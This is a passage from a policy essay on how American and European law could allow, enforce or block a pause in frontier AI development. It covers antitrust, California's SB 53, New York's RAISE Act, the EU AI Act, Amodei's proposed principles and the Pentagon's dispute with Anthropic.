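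*The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, reports that the agencies had issued no replacement by July. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he pointed to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. That statement covers technical warnings about threats, so it would help one laboratory tell another about a dangerous capability, but it offers little guidance on whether they may agree to pause development.

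Officials and companies are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. That is probably true of shared tests and incident reports, but it leaves open whether rivals may agree on the speed of development, which is the question Amodei raised when he asked for government help with coordination.

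Companies could get an answer to that question for one proposal by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, including such letters. One expert warned that agencies lack the expertise to weigh competition against safety and, after the engineers' case, have no clear authority to do so. A letter approving a pause might therefore fail to persuade a judge.

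Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law best known for letting the government compel companies, also lets it organise cooperation between them. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find a possible threat to national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials then sponsor the meetings at which competitors draft an agreement. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

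In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, so using the Act to hold products back would be unusual. Section 708 could still suit a short pause after an AI attack on banks or power grids, because government officials would attend the companies' meetings and the Act already provides a defence against antitrust claims. But the president would have to want the pause, and Trump has refused to slow AI.

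Congress could offer broader protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government don't face triple damages. But the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes allowing such restrictions when they reduce a specific risk, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would instead exempt exchanges of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. As worded, it would protect A's warning to B more clearly than their agreement to stop.

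Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI seems to consider the exemption less urgent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman said in September that the companies needn't wait for one to begin giving the public confidence in their safety.

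A statutory duty to stop is the best of these remedies for a pause that must cover the whole industry. It removes the legal risk and, unlike an exemption, also binds companies that would rather continue. But Congress would have to define the dangerous capabilities and keep the definitions current, and Felstead sees no sign that it is about to try.

### European competition law

An American exemption wouldn't protect companies from European antitrust law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market, and the practices it prohibits include limiting "technical development". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

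European law, however, gives companies more room to justify agreements that restrict competition. Even a serious restriction can be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings for buyers. AI developers could argue that withholding a dangerous model is similar, but nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe as reliably as the manufacturers could calculate the electricity saved.

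The Commission has also punished cooperation that limited safety or quality. Clubic reports that carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars for that agreement. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating a shared safety standard as a maximum.

### The cartel objection

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

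The American Conservative more specifically accuses leading developers of having a financial motive. It argues that they lose money because training costs so much, and that a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. The magazine compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries write codes to limit competition during the Great Depression. It also says that railway companies wanted published fares because secret discounts had undermined their cartels, and that Amodei's inspectors would likewise catch any company that secretly competed.

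The argument about money is strong. In the payoff table, each company gets 3 when they pause together, and an outsider can't tell how much of that comes from safety rather than lower costs. Even an executive who sincerely paused for safety would find it easier to extend the pause if it were profitable.

The claim that a pause would shut out newcomers is less convincing, because smaller developers gain time to catch up if only the most advanced ones stop. The danger to newcomers comes later, when they reach a safety threshold that the established companies helped to set, as aicentral also warns.

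Safeguards could reduce these risks. Abbott suggests independent administrators and strict limits on who sees sensitive data, and would deny protection to schemes that exclude rivals without a technical reason. A pause could also have a fixed end date, so that companies would need new evidence of danger to extend it. The government could require companies to put the money they save on training into safety research, and to publish the accounts.

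Someone also needs the power to end a pause that has turned into a cartel. The Law Reform Institute's proposal would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. A judge could order the companies to compete again, but they would not owe triple damages for having cooperated under the exemption.

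## When law takes up company commitments: American and European rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Until then, a company could depart from its framework with few legal consequences. Laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union also build on company policies, in different ways. The White House has an agreement with six companies, but no court can enforce it.

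A hypothetical case shows how far these rules reach. In its framework, a developer promises to halt training until suitable safeguards exist if a model can disable a power grid without human help. In March 2027, a test shows that a half-trained model can do this. Because a rival is close behind, the developer finishes the run without these safeguards and starts using the model internally.

### California and the broken promise

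California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while no comprehensive federal framework existed.

Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a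 model helped someone make a biological weapon. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities, but the legislature didn't set those thresholds or require developers to halt when a model reaches them.

The developer in the example did promise to halt, so the attorney general has grounds to sue. A developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is unclear how many violations a month of forbidden training would amount to, but a developer that fears losing its lead could easily decide the fine is worth paying.

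The attorney general would also have to find out, and reaching a danger level is not in itself an incident that the developer must report. A later California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, according to CalMatters. The attorney general is more likely to find out from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report such dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, though lawmakers dropped contractors from this protection.

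A cautious developer could avoid the violation by changing its promise first. SB 53 allows companies to revise their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days. If the developer deletes the promise on Monday and resumes training on Tuesday, it has probably complied, and the public may not learn of the change until the following month.

SB 53 provides for fines and gives no official the power to stop the training run. The attorney general might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful business practices. A court might refuse to issue such an order because the legislature chose fines as the remedy for this breach.

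The Federal Trade Commission might also enforce these commitments. It has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving consumers, and its settlements in such cases often bind the company for 20 years. Breaking a promise about AI training is arguably similar, but the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many of them have never read a safety framework.

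### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would apply in the example too. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

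The amended act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An office with permanent staff can follow what a developer does from year to year, whereas a prosecutor usually waits for a complaint. But the office has no clear power to halt training either.

Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei lists among the state laws that Anthropic helped pass, adds outside audits. An auditor who compared the developer's test results with its framework would probably notice the broken promise even if no whistleblower came forward. But audits review past conduct, and this one might take place months after the training run had ended.

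### The European Commission and the finished model

The EU's AI Act starts from a legal duty rather than a company's promise. Article 55 requires the provider of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. Signatories write a framework with levels of risk and commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is close to the promise in the example, except that the company decides what is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the duties in Article 55 still apply to it.

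The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

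If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the model's provider to reduce the risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it, and a refusal can lead to a fine. The provider may instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Providers therefore have a reason to promise a lot, because the Commission can then declare that it has no further grounds for action.

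The Commission's power over training is much less certain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission's guidelines say that a model's life starts with its main pretraining run and that providers should assess systemic risks from then on. The developer in the example could argue that a half-trained model, or one that only its own staff use, isn't on the European market. That argument is weaker if the model helps to run a service that Europeans buy. The Commission's power is clearest when the model is finished and the developer wants to sell it.

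### The White House Accord

The main federal document on company safeguards is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives all the reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

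*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the example, the outside evaluator could report the broken promise to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company corrects any problem. The committee might insist on a halt, or it might decide that the framework was too strict and have it rewritten. Nobody outside the company could overrule the committee.

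The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report.

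Trump's executive order of June 2026 on early access to frontier models is similarly mild. An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days of early access rather than a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The companies liked the result. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane used the occasion to say that safety frameworks should keep developing "through democratic institutions".

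### If the careful developer stops

Now suppose that the developer keeps its promise and halts in March 2027, while its rival trains an equally dangerous model. The American state laws would do little to stop the rival. California's attorney general can hold it only to its own framework. If the rival never promised to halt, or set its threshold higher, it can continue without breaking a promise.

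Most leading AI developers have published frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, from Anthropic and OpenAI to Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Each company wrote its own policy, and no law requires them to agree on when to stop development.

In Europe, the Commission can examine the rival regardless of what it has promised. The developer that halted could help by giving the Commission its test results, because evidence that one model can attack power grids is a good reason to evaluate a similar one. Under the accord, that developer could raise the matter when the companies meet to discuss standards, but the others are free to disagree.

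| | If the developer breaks its promise | If it halts and a rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Same penalty, but only if the rival breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with up to $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of turnover if it has neglected a systemic risk, and restrict the model in Europe | Same powers over the rival if its model is on the European market |
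| White House Accord | Board committee can correct the problem or accept it | Companies can discuss common standards |

The state laws penalise a company that promises to stop and doesn't, but not one that never promised, so companies have an obvious incentive to make no promise.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A lawyer who reads SB 53 might advise a developer to replace "we will halt" with "we will consider appropriate measures, which may include a pause". The new wording still describes how the company deals with dangerous capabilities, as the statute requires, but the company could almost never be found to have broken it.

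Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. If the attorney general accepts the division, Anthropic's voluntary policy can contain ambitious promises that the state can't enforce as part of the framework. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law.

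Anthropic weakened its pause promise in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company gave competition as its reason, although the timing makes the change look like a response to the law. Avoiding a $1 million fine would be a weak motive for such an embarrassing change, especially if Anthropic had already moved its legal duties into another document.

Lawsuits by injured people are a more serious threat to a company than the fine. A victim of an attack on the grid could use the broken promise as evidence that the developer knew the danger and continued anyway. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability, even for companies that obey every safety rule. He is probably right, since the threat of damages gives a developer a reason to be careful where no regulator is looking. But companies also have more reason to keep their promises vague when breaking them is more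 expensive.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to revise their policies. Amodei wrote in June that when Anthropic bound itself to a fixed list of safety requirements, requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A law that held companies to the original wording of every promise would make this worse.

A legislature can deal with vague promises by setting a minimum itself. It could require each framework to name a capability at which training stops, or set the threshold in law and leave companies free to promise more. It could also require companies to wait 30 days after publishing a weaker promise before it takes effect, so that the developer in the example couldn't change its policy in the middle of a dangerous run. Companies could still update their frameworks when they learned something, but they would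 have to publish each change before relying on it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a law that would not depend on company promises at all. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out the five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.

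2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its internal use or its training through a clear procedure.

3. Independent evaluators with employee-like access check how the company's safety measures work in practice.

4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.

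5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle would let an agency stop the run in the example even if the developer had never promised to halt, and stop the rival's run on the same ground. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because the agency wouldn't have to wait for an imminent danger. Parekh notes that in September Amodei was still considering a limit on the computing power that companies may spend on capabilities research. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

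This is a large change from June, when Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a power to block or reverse their release. His new proposal also covers models that companies never release, which makes sense if he is right that the greatest danger may come from models that help build their successors.

The 60- to 90-day wait is aimed at that danger. If a new frontier model came out every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 50% to 75%, compared with about 12% for Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The effect would be smaller in practice because older models could keep helping with research during the wait, and they already help a lot. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

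Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks these waits are too short. According to Common Dreams, he said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He may underrate the fifth principle, under which an agency could halt a model for as long as its safeguards lagged behind. But that depends on where the agency sets the thresholds, which Amodei would leave to officials.

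Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody knows how to reliably tell what dangers a model might pose. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to letting a passed test settle the matter, but a weaker one to giving an agency the power to block training, since officials who doubt the tests could use that power more readily.

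Their colleagues found a related weakness in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A rule based on assessed risk would give companies reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. But risk assessments are subjective, so such a rule works badly under a malicious or incompetent government. The project also proposes requirements on how companies allocate their computing power. Officials can count chips more objectively than they can judge danger, though a company could still build something dangerous while meeting these requirements.

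### The draft bill Anthropic took to Congress

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

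The figures resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to describe the risks that a company must plan for. The draft instead used them to limit when the government may act, and it also required the risk to be imminent. A half-trained model that could disable a power grid, but that nobody had yet connected to anything, would probably not meet this test.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had advocated since June. Safety advocates were angry because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but pointed out that this draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. He suggested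 that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. That would be a fair test of the company's sincerity, because Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities.

### Other proposals for national rules

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. In the example, it would stop both companies immediately, without requiring an official or evaluator to judge either model first.

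Such a ban is difficult to draft. Existing models already surpass people at many intellectual tasks and fail at others, so a court would need a more precise test. The temporary pause would end only when the government produced comprehensive regulations, so it could last for years if Congress couldn't agree on them.

A bipartisan compromise might look more like the draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

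OpenAI has also asked for national rules. Its 2026 blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the blueprint lists obligations without mentioning what has to exist before companies can meet them. For instance, companies can't publish comparable reports until they run comparable tests.

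The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November are a separate matter because, as Parekh notes, the government would have no role in enforcing them. A company can want both national testing and an industry agreement, but only national testing would bind a developer that stayed out of the agreement.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could write the common tests that the White House Accord lacks, and engineers would probably revise them faster than legislators could. The rival in the example, or any other developer, could ignore a result it disliked unless a statute required developers to meet the body's standards. Under such a statute, a failed test could stop a model.

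### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

A federal law could leave the state laws in place or displace them, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Federal requirements can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei objected that this would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The attempt failed, and Trump later signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge one in court.

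Supporters of preemption reasonably worry that fifty states could set fifty different thresholds, and that a developer might have to stop training a model in one state that it could lawfully train in the next. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by a former government official, would make frontier developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, and would bar certain kinds of state AI law for three years. People harmed by AI could still sue under existing law. Those lawsuits might be enough for ordinary products, but no one would have the power to stop a dangerous training run during those three years.

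In June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, and it wanted states to keep control of subjects such as child safety. The company's October draft would have preempted some state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be a floor. In the example, if Congress allowed officials to block only imminent disasters and made this a ceiling, California couldn't give its own officials the power to halt the run.

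California has itself used preemption. SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from making rules for frontier models, presumably for the same reason the federal government gives for restraining the states.

### The new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the AI podcast host Wiblin puts them at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. On those figures, a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, the usual way for a minority to block legislation. Wiblin thinks this is probably possible, since several Republican senators have pushed for action on AI.

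Trump could still veto the bill. To override him, Congress needs two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would take the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House, which is unlikely for a bill that lets an agency stop training. A weaker bill might win those votes, but it might also be too weak to be worth the effort.

Wiblin suggests ways to make progress anyway. Congress could attach funding for a stronger AI regulator to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto. Senators could hold up nominees for AI posts. Committees could question developers under oath about which models they are training and which safety results they haven't published. This last step needs no new law and would help with one of SB 53's main weaknesses, that officials may never hear about a broken promise.

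His most interesting suggestion is that Congress could require companies to secure their models' weights before they train anything more powerful. This would be a mandated pause for any company that couldn't meet the standard. Because members of both parties worry that China is stealing the weights of American models, it might win votes from people who would never support a bill called a pause. It would do nothing about a model that was secure but dangerous in other ways.

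Until Congress acts, the states are the most likely source of new American rules. Wiblin wants California to take big steps immediately as a stopgap. Its legislature could amend SB 53 to include a power to halt training, and its courts could enforce that power more easily than those of most states because several leading developers have their headquarters in California. Companies would probably challenge the law as a burden on interstate commerce or move some of their work elsewhere.

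### Outside the regulator's territory

The EU has no such power over companies based in California, but it controls access to a large market. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A developer that wants European customers may find it simplest to meet European standards everywhere, because it trains a model once and sells it in many countries. Changes made during training then protect people outside Europe as well. A European ban on sales would not protect them, because the developer could keep training the model and sell it everywhere else.

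The Commission has no power over a Chinese rival with no European customers, and American law has little, apart from controls on the chips the rival buys. Amodei wants to tighten these controls and cut off remote access from China to data centres abroad, partly to lengthen the American lead and so give companies more room for caution. Neither measure would give anyone the authority to order a pause in China.

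That would require governments to agree. The AI Futures Project recommends making domestic pacing international as early as possible. The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel as an incident hotline. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call might prevent Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, so the channel doesn't help either government check whether the other's developers have stopped a training run.

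## When a government opposes a company's limits: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and tried to cut the company off from military contractors. Four months later, another department stopped Anthropic from supplying a model it wanted to sell.

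### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million while these restrictions were in place, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

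In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken his order.

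Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in San Francisco, noted that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

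Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A day later, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

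### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252, the other law Hegseth used, defines risk more narrowly.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
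| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

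Lin had suspended the measures before her on 26 March. By August the government had abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic might interfere with models already running on military systems. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change those models or switch them off. The government's remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, which officials blamed largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

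The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, two of the three judges held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that this reading lets the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces terms officials dislike.

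The judges also drew different conclusions from the Pentagon's continued negotiations. The D.C. majority thought they showed that Anthropic's public statements hadn't caused the exclusion, while Lin saw them as proof that officials didn't really consider the company dangerous.

Both explanations may be partly right. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but retaliation better explains why Hegseth tried to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

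In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

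On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

### Who decides on lawful military use

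Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for military operations even if it never intends sabotage.

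As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander would have good reason to object to calling a software company during an attack.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only that it could refuse to sell Claude for purposes it considered unsafe or wrong. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

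This is a good defence as long as there are other suppliers. Hegseth said he had many to choose from. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Elected officials could therefore still decide to use AI for a lawful military purpose without Anthropic's help.

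The defence would be weaker if Anthropic were the only company able to build such a model, or if every supplier adopted the same restrictions, because the companies would then have made the decision for the government. A coordinated pause by all frontier developers would raise the same problem, since officials who wanted a more capable model couldn't buy one from anyone. Companies that plan to stop together therefore need public approval more than a company that stops alone does.

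### From restrictions on use to a pause

Anthropic kept developing models throughout the dispute, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a pause. The Pentagon objected to limits on a finished product, whereas a pause in training would leave the models already installed on military systems working and only delay better ones.

A pause on release could cause more legal trouble. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for rehearing, quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that withheld a promised update because the new model had failed a safety test might therefore be unable to use that reason as a defence. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even cover a software supplier that can cut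 off a customer for not paying.

A supply chain designation only lets the government stop buying, which is a weak threat against a company that has decided not to sell. The designation would hurt the company more if officials also removed its older models.

Free speech law would give a pausing company limited protection. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government, but she didn't say the Pentagon had to accept its contract terms. By her reasoning, the government could drop a supplier for pausing, but couldn't punish it for explaining why.

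Anthropic's finances are also an imperfect guide to how a company would fare in a pause. The company told Lin that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude, and by November investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion. Private customers could make up for lost government business because they could still buy everything Anthropic made, whereas a long pause would disappoint them too.

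### Whether a government could compel a company to continue

If Anthropic postponed its next model indefinitely and the president wanted it for the armed forces, the obvious legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use. The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders.

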